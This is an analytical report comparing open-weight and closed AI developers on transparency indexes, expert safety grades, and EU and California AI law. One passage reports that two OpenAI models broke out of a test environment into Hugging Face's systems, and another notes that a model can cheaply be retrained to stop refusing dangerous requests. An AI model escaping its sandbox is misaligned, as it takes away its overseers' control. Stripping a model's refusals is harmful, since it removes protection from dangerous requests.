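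Fewer companies cooperated, too. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. The companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25.

Part of that difference is because secretive companies are less likely to volunteer a report. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators based on things anyone could find if they existed, such as downloadable weights and terms of use. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of those six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. This gap is proportionally smaller than the one in total scores, which suggests that not writing a report also lowers a company's score, since outsiders can hardly find information such as an internal organization chart by searching the web.

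The choice of companies matters even more. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only five or six points, about a third of the overall drop. The rest comes from changes in the sample. The five developers that left had averaged more than 60 points in 2024, while the four that joined averaged 21.5 in 2025.

Of the nine companies, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The other four lost fewer than ten each. Mistral's fall coincided with its switch to a closed flagship model and with the researchers having to write its report.

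There is still good evidence that some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. It had also described in some detail how it warns and suspends users who break its rules, but the equivalent document for o3 has very little about this. AI21 Labs, which had the third-highest score in 2025, stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy it used. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. A company can become less transparent without withdrawing anything, because each edition of the index covers the company's current flagship model and its older disclosures are about older models.

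The membership of the open and closed groups also changed. Meta is the only company that was in the open group in both 2023 and 2025, so the open groups that led in those two editions consisted of almost entirely different developers. Meta fell from first place to ninth, losing 23 points while its flagship remained open-weight. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66 after switching from a closed flagship to an open one, but Amazon also rose, from 12 to 39, with a closed flagship in both years.

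## Why open-weight developers lead the transparency index on average

Open developers averaged 50.0 points in the 2025 index, compared with 34.9 for closed developers. IBM's score accounts for much of that lead, and the typical open developer scored lower than the typical closed one. Open developers tend to disclose more about how they build their models, but which customers a company serves predicts its total score better than whether it releases weights.

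### IBM's part in the lead

The open group has only five members, with scores of 95, 66, 32, 31 and 26. Its median is 32, below the closed group's 37. Wan and colleagues describe the open group as split in two. IBM and AI21 Labs disclose a lot, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, arguably the most prominent open developers of 2025, all finished in the bottom half.

Without IBM, the open average falls to 38.8 and the lead shrinks to less than four points. This test is harsh on the open group because it removes only that group's best score. If Writer, the highest-scoring closed developer, is also excluded, the closed average falls to 29.6 and the open lead is about nine points.

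Comparing the companies in pairs limits the effect of IBM's very high score, because only which company scores higher counts, not by how much. The open developer scores higher in 24 of the 40 possible pairings of an open developer with a closed one. An even split would be 20, so open developers are slightly ahead by this measure.

Open-weight developers used to have a higher median score than closed developers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found a gap of 5.5 points. In 2023, Stanford CRFM had made the stronger claim that open developers were "reliably more transparent", but warned that this might not hold beyond the well-funded companies it had assessed. By 2025, open developers were no longer reliably more transparent even among those companies.

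### How easily chance could produce the gap

With only 13 companies, a gap of this size could be a coincidence. A permutation test measures how easily that could happen by repeatedly dividing the 13 scores at random into five labeled "open" and eight labeled "closed". If releasing weights had nothing to do with transparency, the gap between the real groups would probably be typical of the gaps between these random ones.

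There are 1,287 ways to choose five companies out of 13, few enough to check them all. The five open developers scored 250 points in total. Because the total for all 13 companies is fixed, labeling any five of them "open" produces a gap at least as large as the real one exactly when their scores add up to at least 250.

Whether a deal gets there depends mostly on the three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs:

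- All 45 deals with all three of them in the open pile reach 250.
- Of the 360 deals with exactly two of them, 151 do.
- Of the 630 deals with exactly one, 3 do.
- None of the 252 deals without any of them do.

That makes 199 of the 1,287 deals, or about 15%. The closed pile leads by at least as much in another 185 deals, so a gap this large in either direction turns up about 30% of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference statistically significant.

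A sample of 13 companies is too small to reveal a moderate link between openness and transparency, so the result does not rule one out. The earlier editions add some evidence for a link, since almost entirely different open developers led in 2023 and 2025. But the 15-point gap alone does not prove that open developers are more transparent, because it is based on very little data.

### Where the 15 points come from

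Wan and colleagues published each company's percentage score for most of the index's subdomains. Converting these percentages back into points shows which subdomains produce the gap.

| Part of the index | Indicators | Open average | Closed average | Open lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 12 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Size, makeup and availability of the data | 5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
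| Computing power, energy and water | 9 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Open weights and basic model information | 5 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Rest of the model domain | 25 | 13.2 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| Six of the seven downstream subdomains | 33 | 15.8 | 16.4 | −0.6 |
| Indicators without published subdomain scores | 11 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

The figures are rounded, so some leads differ slightly from the gap between the averages beside them. The last row combines eight upstream indicators, on subjects such as data processing and training methods, with three accountability indicators.

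Releasing a model's weights earns a developer one point and lets it earn others with little extra effort. Anyone who downloads the model can see its size and architecture, so the developer has little reason to withhold them. The published counts imply that all five open developers, and none of the closed ones, earned the point for describing their model's architecture in detail. All five also earned the point for basic properties, such as size and types of input, while Writer was the only closed developer to do so.

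Together, the open-weights indicator and the four on model information account for 3.7 of the 15.1 points, about a quarter of the lead. Releasing weights automatically earns almost all of those 3.7 points. The exception is that one of the four model-information indicators covers which other models the company built its model from, which a file of weights may not reveal. All five open developers disclosed this, but so did Anthropic and Writer.

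These points still reflect real disclosures. Amazon, Google and OpenAI earned no points for model information, and their customers know less as a result. But the points show only that a company released its weights, which was already public. They aren't evidence that open developers are more forthcoming about anything else.

The upstream domain provides better evidence. Data and computing, the first three rows of the table, account for 7.5 points of the gap. Wan and colleagues report that open developers also led slightly on downstream indicators as a whole, so the entire upstream domain accounts for roughly nine points.

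IBM's perfect upstream score raises the open average here too. But on the 26 indicators in those three rows, the median open developer earned 7 points and the median closed developer earned 2. The open developer did better in 35 of the 40 pairs, compared with 24 for total scores. When the card-dealing test is repeated with these points, 71 of the 1,287 deals (5.5%) produce a gap at least as large as the real one, which is close to the usual 5% threshold. The 2023 and 2024 editions had already reported an upstream lead, so the pattern wasn't first found by searching the 2025 scores.

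Even the more secretive open developers disclose some details of how they train their models. DeepSeek disclosed how long its final training run took, what hardware it used, who provided the computing power and how the company divided that power internally. Meta published the hours of chip time used to train Llama 4 and estimated that training emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. Four of the five companies that disclosed the size of their training data were open developers, and the fifth was Writer.

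One plausible reason is that people who download a model often want to retrain it or build on it, and need technical documentation to do that well. A company that has already released its model may also have less to protect. Neither reason applies to usage statistics or rules for users, and the two groups score nearly the same on the downstream indicators, which cover these topics. In 2023, Stanford CRFM interpreted its results as evidence against the belief that closed developers would disclose more about how their models are used because they control that use. The 2025 downstream scores don't support that belief, but they don't show a clear advantage for open developers either.

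### Companies that sell to businesses disclose more

Wan and colleagues also sorted the companies by customer. They classed a company as an enterprise seller if it offers its flagship only through a programming interface, as a consumer company if it has only a mobile app, and as a hybrid if it has both. The four enterprise sellers (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) average 68 points, and the seven hybrids average 30.

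That 38-point gap is two and a half times the gap between open and closed developers. It would rarely occur by chance. Of the 715 ways to choose four of the 13 companies, only three give a total score as high as that of the four enterprise sellers.

If business customers fully explained the higher average of open-weight developers, open and closed developers with the same kind of customer would score about the same. The next table compares them and separates companies that wrote their own reports for the index from those that left this to the researchers.

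| Companies compared | Open average | Closed average | Open lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise sellers (2 open, 2 closed) | 80.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| Hybrids (2 open, 5 closed) | 29.0 | 30.8 | −1.8 |
| Consumer companies (1 open, 1 closed) | 31.0 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| Company wrote the report (3 open, 4 closed) | 64.0 | 46.8 | 17.3 |
| Researchers wrote the report (2 open, 4 closed) | 29.0 | 23.0 | 6.0 |

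Open-weight developers have a large lead among enterprise sellers but none among hybrids, the group that includes most of the best-known chatbot makers. The consumer comparison is of little use because it is between Meta and Midjourney, which makes an image generator.

Enterprise sellers make up two-fifths of the open group and a quarter of the closed group. If every company had scored the average for its customer type, the open group would have led by about five points. Customer type may therefore explain about a third of the lead. The other ten points depend heavily on IBM, which scored at least 23 points higher than every other enterprise seller.

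Business customers have good reason to care about transparency. A bank that builds a model into its own product takes on some of the model's risks, so it may ask where the training data came from before it signs a contract. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday is less likely to ask. IBM advertises Granite to business customers partly by pointing out that competitors have trained on pirated data. Stanford CRFM found that enterprise sellers earned around five times as many upstream points as the other companies, on average.

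The enterprise sellers in the index may be unusually willing to disclose information. One company that refused to take part told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused businesses like its own. The enterprise average might have been much lower if more such companies had taken part.

### Participation, lawsuits and missing developers

Writing a report raises a company's score a great deal, especially on the upstream indicators. On 59% of those indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point. But this explains little of the open developers' lead, because the two groups wrote reports at similar rates (three of the five open developers and four of the eight closed ones). Based on the average scores of companies that did and did not write reports, that difference accounts for about three points.

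The table shows that open developers lead both among companies that wrote reports and among those that did not. Among those that wrote reports, the lead depends almost entirely on IBM. Without IBM, the remaining open developers, AI21 Labs and Meta, average 48.5, compared with 46.8 for the four closed developers.

Copyright suits are another possible cause. Wan and colleagues suggest that these suits discourage companies from describing their training data, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. The two sets of data indicators contribute 5.4 points to the open developers' lead, so lawsuits could help explain it if they mainly threatened closed developers. But authors have also sued Meta, an open developer, which earned 4 of the 12 points for data acquisition. Google also earned 4, Anthropic 3 and OpenAI 1. Fear of lawsuits may well explain why nearly all developers disclose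 so little about data, but it doesn't separate open developers from closed ones very well, and it gives companies no obvious reason to withhold unrelated information such as their water use.

The choice of developers can widen or narrow the gap. The index excludes Ai2 because it is a non-profit. If Ai2 joined the open group with a score of 85, the open average would rise to 55.8 and the lead to 21 points. That score is hypothetical, but a group of critics gave a fully documented research model an 85 in 2023.

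The researchers also contacted Zhipu AI, Stability AI and 01.AI, which have all released open-weight models, but none took part. If all three had taken part and scored 29, the average for Alibaba and DeepSeek, the open developers' average would have fallen to 42 and their lead to about seven points. The 15.1-point lead therefore reflects which companies the researchers scored as well as how open developers behave.

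### What happened when companies changed their release strategy

Comparing different companies can't show whether releasing weights makes a company more transparent. Tracking companies that switch between open and closed flagship models is a more direct test, but only three switched between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the index.

Mistral lost 37 points after closing its flagship model, including all 15 of its upstream points. That drop would be expected if openness encouraged disclosure, although a change in who wrote Mistral's report could explain much of it. IBM fits the same pattern, gaining 31 points after switching from a closed flagship to an open one. But 13 of those points came downstream, where open developers in general have no clear advantage.

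AI21 Labs also opened its flagship, but its large rise since 2023 came before the switch. Its score jumped in 2024, when the index began asking companies for reports and its flagship was still the closed Jurassic-2. A year later, with the open-weight Jamba as its flagship, AI21 Labs scored lower.

Some companies' scores also changed substantially without a switch between open and closed release. Meta lost points in all three domains while keeping its flagship model open, and Writer gained 16 points, 11 of them in the downstream domain, while keeping its flagship closed. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation between companies to how much priority each gives to transparency.

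### The charge that the index undervalues openness

Some researchers who build open models think the index understates their lead. In October 2023, soon after the first edition came out, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) presented a critique that Lambert had written with three other researchers. EleutherAI, a research group that develops and releases open models, published a revised version.

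The critics argue that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Their main example is BLOOM-Z, an open-weight model from a research collaboration called BigScience. The index had assessed it as the flagship model of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, although only 4 of BLOOM-Z's 19 authors worked there. BLOOM-Z scored 53 on the index, but the critics regraded it at 85.

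Some of the critics' corrections concern plain errors. The critics say the scorers gave BLOOM-Z no credit for disclosing who owned the computers it was trained on, although its research paper names the owner, and missed training data documentation that its model card links to. By their count, BLOOM-Z lost at least seven more points because the scorers expected a company's terms of service and did not accept a software license that covered the same topics.

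The critics also found more than ten questions that make no sense for a model that people download and run themselves. These included questions about how many people the model affected and what share of its applications belonged to each market sector. BigScience could not know this, and secretly tracking users would have been a serious breach of trust.

These are strong objections to BLOOM-Z's score, but the regrade is not independent. The critics acknowledge that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. The first version of their regrade gave it 87 rather than 85. If 85 is right, the average score of the three open developers in the 2023 index should have been nearly 11 points higher, and that edition considerably understated the open lead.

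The critics say the 2023 index gave only 3 of its 100 points for releasing both weights and training data. The index's researchers replied, in messages the critics quote, that open weights helped a developer earn 6 points. The critics found that GPT-4, a closed model, had earned 5 of those 6. They had overlooked the point GPT-4 did not earn in the first version of their critique, and they acknowledge this in the revised version.

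Much of this disagreement is about what "transparency" means. Lambert defines it as "openness in good faith", and by that definition an index that gives so little credit for weights fails to measure transparency. The index measures public information about companies, and weights are one item among many. If it had given weights ten points in 2025, all five open developers would have received nine extra points and no closed developer would have. The open developers' average lead would have grown by nine points without anyone learning anything new about the companies.

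The critics also call the index mostly a "pay-to-win game", in which large companies can hire staff to write whatever documents it requires. The criticism has some merit. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that effort strongly affects scores, and that almost all of IBM's answers in 2025 followed the format of the examples in their template. But size alone has not secured a high score. The startups Writer and AI21 Labs scored far above Google, Amazon and Meta, which could easily afford the staff.

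The critics also object to giving points for writing about possible harms, and compare this to a gun maker handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. The comparison works for general warnings, but it is less fair to a company that publishes its own test results, since outsiders learn something that only the company knew.

Lambert reports that Shayne Longpre, one of the index's researchers, privately acknowledged flaws in the method but said the team had preferred to do something about transparency anyway.

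### What the 2025 indicators changed

Several changes in the 2025 edition address these complaints. The critics had objected that developers who rent computers may not know how much energy they used. Such developers can now get credit for explaining why the information is unavailable. Several questions about usage now cover only the channels for which a developer has data. The new edition drops the question about government inquiries, which the critics considered unfair to developers that had received none. Wan and colleagues also describe the index more plainly as a measure of companies. They thank Lambert for reviewing the new indicators, though that doesn't mean he endorses the result.

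The new edition also covers more of what researchers need to check or repeat a company's work. Seven indicators now assess open weights, outside access to the training data, a description of the data detailed enough to recreate it, training code, and the materials to reproduce three kinds of evaluation. IBM earned six of these points, AI21 Labs earned two, and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each earned only the point for open weights.

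Weights and data are worth only three points, as they were in 2023, so the critics' main complaint still applies. But their argument about inapplicable questions is much weaker for the open developers in the 2025 index than it was for BLOOM-Z. DeepSeek and Alibaba both run apps and paid interfaces for their models, so they have their own usage data, but they scored no points on the questions about disclosing it.

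## Expert panels and legal duties: how developers compare on accountability

Open-weight developers lead closed ones on disclosure but not on accountability. On the FMTI's three accountability indicators, closed developers average slightly more points. The seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also gave their three best governance grades to closed developers. Both results depend heavily on a few weak companies, and both assessments mostly reward written policies, so neither shows that keeping a model closed makes a company accountable.

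### The FMTI's accountability points, company by company

Wan and colleagues leave the three accountability indicators (on review bodies, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments) out of their table of subdomain scores, but most of the results can be worked out by subtraction. Mistral, for example, scored 18 in total. The published subdomains account for 17 points, and Mistral earned no upstream points, so the remaining point must be for accountability.

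Similar reasoning gives exact results for OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Midjourney and xAI. The published averages, medians and standard deviations for each domain determine the results for four more developers. AI21 Labs and Writer earned five points between them, but the figures don't show which got three and which got two.

| Developer | Weights | Accountability (of 3) | Monitoring after release (of 7) | Downstream mitigations (of 5) |
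|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 2 or 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Open | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | Open | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Google | Closed | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Writer | Closed | 2 or 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Amazon | Closed | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Mistral | Closed | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Midjourney | Closed | 0 | 0 | 2 |
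| xAI | Closed | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The closed developers' average accountability score is higher by at most 0.35 of a point, and by only 0.03 if AI21 Labs got the three, so the two groups are practically tied. Scores differ much more within each group, since both include companies with full marks and companies with none.

Adding these points to the other downstream scores gives closed developers an average of about 18 out of 36, and open developers about 17. But Wan and colleagues write that open developers lead in all three domains, so either that sentence or one of their tables must be slightly wrong.

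### Conduct after release

Closed developers also averaged higher on two groups of indicators about what happens once a model is in use. On post-deployment monitoring, which includes how a company handles reports of misuse, closed developers earned 45% of the points and open developers earned 40%. On downstream mitigations, which include the protections a company builds into its products or recommends to other developers to guard against attacks, closed developers earned 83% and open developers earned 64%.

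Both gaps depend on the weakest companies. Four of the 13 earned nothing for monitoring: Alibaba and DeepSeek in the open group, and Midjourney and xAI in the closed group. Without those four, the open developers lead on monitoring, 67% to 60%, and trail only slightly on mitigations, 93% to 97%. Each group has two of these very secretive companies, but they lower the open group's average more because it has five members and the closed group has eight.

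Alibaba and DeepSeek are also the index's two Chinese companies, and they got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that accountability disclosures may be harder to find through English-language searches, although a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra round of searching. They also note that some indicators may assume American or Western arrangements, so the index might miss ways that a Chinese company coordinates with its government.

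A company can earn some of these points by disclosing that it lacks a safeguard. According to the scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, a company can earn one point by stating that it has no reward program for people who find flaws in its model, and another by stating that it has no policy against suing outside researchers who test the model in good faith. Meta earned its two monitoring points for a reward program and a process for reporting flaws. It disclosed nothing about lawsuits against researchers or how it deals with misuse.

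The notes also include the caveat that once a company has released a model's weights through one channel, other people can pass them on through channels the company doesn't know about. Meta named none of its main distribution channels. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic listed four for Claude 4 and stated that there were no others, which no company that has released a model's weights could honestly state about that model.

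### An expert panel's grades

The Future of Life Institute uses expert grades instead of the FMTI's yes-or-no questions. For the fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

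Anthropic came first overall with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These are the grades in the two domains closest to accountability and transparency:

| Company | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | No |
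| Z.ai | F | D | Yes |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | D- | No |

The institute doesn't sort the companies by whether they release weights, and some are hard to classify. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI kept their flagship models closed, while DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released the weights of their leading models. Alibaba offers both open and closed models, and Mistral has moved between the two. Meta counted as an open developer in the FMTI because of Llama 4, which was an old model by mid-2026.

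On the institute's scale, a B counts as 3.0 and an F as 0. The closed group's average governance grade is at least 0.8 higher than the open group's, however Alibaba, Mistral and Meta are classified. But xAI, a closed developer, failed alongside DeepSeek and Z.ai, so keeping weights secret isn't enough to earn a good grade.

The sample also leaves out IBM and AI21 Labs, the open developers most likely to do well, because the institute mainly selects companies with the most capable models. IBM got full marks on the FMTI's accountability indicators, so its absence probably makes open developers look worse on governance than they would in a broader comparison.

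### What the governance grade measures

Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company has published, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is about whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. These indicators bear on accountability because regulators and journalists often depend on insiders for information. But the selection is narrow, and a company could get a good grade here without giving people harmed by its products any way to seek redress.

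Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) reported that OpenAI was the only one a year earlier, and that it published its policy only after news reports about the restrictive agreements it had made staff sign. Google DeepMind and Meta got some credit for related measures or for details they gave in the survey.

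A published policy is weak evidence that a company listens to its staff. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI workers who want to report risks, calls publication "Level 1 Transparency". Its second level requires companies to track how many reports they receive, how many of the people who make them suffer retaliation, and how satisfied those people are. The index's reviewers concluded that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. They criticized Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from disparaging the company.

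The failing grades for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are based largely on missing evidence. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, and others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. An F is a fair grade for transparency if a company has published nothing, but it is weak evidence of how the company would treat an employee who raised an alarm.

### Why closed developers also lead on information sharing

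The grades for information sharing cover different information from the FMTI, so the two can differ without contradicting each other. The FMTI has repeatedly found open developers to be more transparent on average, with their clearest lead on training data, computing power, energy and model architecture. None of the Future of Life Institute's ten indicators in this domain covers those subjects.

Two of the ten cover technical documents: the system prompt (the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot before a conversation starts) and the behavior specification (a description of how the company wants its model to act). Anthropic had published both, OpenAI only a specification, and xAI only some of its prompts. The other six had published neither.

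People who run an open-weight model themselves can write their own system prompt, so the developer's matters less to them. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also operate chatbots, whose users have as much reason as Claude's users to want to see the system prompts.

Another five indicators cover voluntary cooperation, including signing the EU's Code of Practice for AI models, reporting to a G7 scheme, and making the safety commitments that companies agreed to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The remaining three cover reporting serious incidents, talking publicly about extreme risks, and lobbying on AI laws. Companies get no credit in this domain for publishing their training data.

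A researcher who wants to reproduce a model needs the information that the FMTI emphasizes, while a legislator worried about a catastrophe may care more about incident reports. Both selections of topics are therefore reasonable, but the two sets of results can't both serve as a general measure of transparency.

### Reasons for caution about the grades

The reviewers have a lot of discretion. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer might base a governance grade mostly on legal structure and another mostly on retaliation. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether a C reflects agreement or an average of a B and a D, whereas anyone can look up why the FMTI team gave or withheld each point. However, the institute's reviewers can consider a company's actual conduct, as they did with Meta, while the FMTI's scorers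 must award a point for any adequate disclosure.

The institute also campaigns on AI policy, and its views affect what it measures. One information-sharing indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company therefore does better on two of ten indicators by agreeing or cooperating with its assessor. The institute's policy views don't obviously favor closed developers, since OpenAI and Google are unlikely to support such a ban. Its focus on extreme risks may favor closed developers more, because the companies that publish research on those risks are mostly closed.

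Companies that didn't answer the survey could be marked down twice, on the survey indicator and on other indicators for lack of evidence. All four that didn't answer got a D- or an F for governance. But Z.ai did answer and still failed, so not answering can't fully explain the low grades.

Chinese and American companies are also difficult to compare because American companies often make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies tend to follow government rules and draft standards, according to the institute's notes for reviewers. Chinese authorities can fine AI service providers up to 50 million yuan (roughly $7 million) or 5% of turnover, suspend a service or revoke a license. Under the public administration definition that this comparison began with, DeepSeek therefore has a forum with power to impose consequences, even though the company has published almost nothing about its governance.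 That power does not show whether the forum is independent or whether it protects the public's interests instead of the state's.

### What European law requires of open developers

Ignoring a regulator is riskier for a company than ignoring a bad grade. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, roughly what the FMTI calls foundation models, since 2 August 2025, though nobody could enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

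The Act gives open-source models a partial exemption. Developers normally have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and separate documentation for businesses that build on the model. Article 53 waives both duties if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

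The license is an important condition. IBM, Alibaba and DeepSeek used standard open-source licenses for their 2025 flagships. Meta's Llama license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and under the Commission's guidelines, such restrictions disqualify a model. An open-weight developer may therefore have to give regulators the same paperwork as a closed one.

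For models that qualify, the law treats openness as a partial substitute for accountability. This makes sense for the architecture, which anyone with the weights can inspect, but less sense for the training process and the tests a developer ran, which the weights don't reveal.

The exemption does not cover the duties concerning training data. Every developer, open or closed, must have a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of its training content. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to improve transparency in an area where nearly all companies have been secretive. Improvement will take time, because the Act gives developers until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before August 2025. These include all 13 flagships in the 2025 index.

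Most of the Act's other disclosures go to regulators or business customers, not the public. If the law works, it should therefore increase accountability more than it increases FMTI scores.

### Who has signed the Code of Practice

The Commission offers developers a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to comply with the Act. By December 2025, seven of the eight closed developers in the FMTI had signed it, although xAI had accepted only part of it. IBM was the only one of the five open developers to sign.

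If signing were unrelated to openness, a split this lopsided against open developers would occur only about 3% of the time. But location accounts for much of the split. The three companies based outside Europe and the United States (AI21 Labs, Alibaba and DeepSeek) are all open developers, and none had signed. Among the European and American companies, one of the two open developers and seven of the eight closed ones had signed.

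The partial exemption may also give some open developers less reason to sign. A company can also meet its duties without signing the code, or sign it and then break it. The signatories include xAI and Mistral, which both failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment. As a group, the signatories scored 11.2 points higher on the FMTI than the other companies, but without IBM that lead falls to about four points.

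### Enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, had found the office very cooperative before August. He now thinks it expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply.

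*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three new channels for reporting problems to the office: one for complaints from the public, one for businesses that build on a model, and a confidential one for people who work with its developer. A small firm that builds a product on an open-weight model can therefore complain to a regulator with the power to question the developer, a power the firm does not get by downloading the weights.

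The office's capacity is more doubtful. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office also depends on companies to report problems. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post.

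*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This is much closer to real accountability than an index score, because the Commission can demand answers and punish a company that refuses to give them. Both companies are mainly closed developers, but they may have been questioned simply because the known incidents happened there, and being questioned is not a sign of good conduct.

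### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

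Unlike the EU's law, California's SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, but its computing threshold excludes many of them. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B used 5.66 × 10²³ calculations in its final training run, less than a hundredth of California's threshold and about an eighteenth of the EU's. IBM, which has the best disclosure record, therefore avoids the strictest duties in both places, which is reasonable if larger models are more dangerous.

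Five of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded had published safety frameworks by June 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five are American. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published none, so the public has fewer promises to hold them to. This doesn't prove that they broke California's law, which applies only to developers that passed the computing threshold.

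Developers can change their promises. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Under SB 53, the state can penalize a large developer for violating its own framework, but the developer can rewrite that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A newer Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring independent audits.

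### Who answers for a model that anyone can copy

Supporters of open release can argue that it spreads accountability to more people. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers chooses the instructions, the safeguards and the customers, and it answers to financial regulators and courts for the results. European law already places some duties on the organization using a model. As 高 explains, an organization that uses AI to make a deepfake must label it, whoever developed the model. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Yicai that a single clear chain of responsibility is hard to establish, and that governments and the companies providing applications and the underlying technology all have to share responsibility.

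This works best when the deployer is an identifiable business with a reputation to protect, and works badly for anonymous users and firms that alter a model and pass it on. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less. A firm that does this can therefore avoid those duties, and the original developer can truthfully say that it didn't make the altered version.

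Critics of open release also point out that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release. Such an order can work because Anthropic and its partners control the computers that run the model. The AI Act allows the Commission to order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, that order could end official downloads and shut down the developer's own service, but it couldn't remove copies that people had already made.

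The same difference affects ordinary corrections. Anthropic gives customers at least six months' notice before it retires a model, according to Stanford CRFM, and can then switch it off. Meta can publish a safer version of Llama, but users decide whether to adopt it.

A company can control a model without being accountable for it. Anthropic refused to identify its largest government contracts and business customers to the FMTI team. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he didn't know how the US military had used Claude in connection with a strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. A closed developer may be able to investigate and intervene, but outsiders benefit only if someone can make it do so and explain what it found.

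The critics have the stronger argument about harm discovered after release, because spreading responsibility among many users can't replace the ability to stop a dangerous model. But the developer can still be held accountable for deciding to release the weights. It is clear who made that decision and when, and Meta has published the risk thresholds that are supposed to govern its own releases. Since nobody can reverse a release, outsiders need to examine the decision beforehand. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company, open or closed, had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

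## Technical studies of what released weights and data let outsiders check

Independent reviewers can test many more of a developer's claims about a fully open model than about a closed one because they have access to more of it. But nobody has yet shown that any large model's published data produced its published weights.

### What openness checklists count

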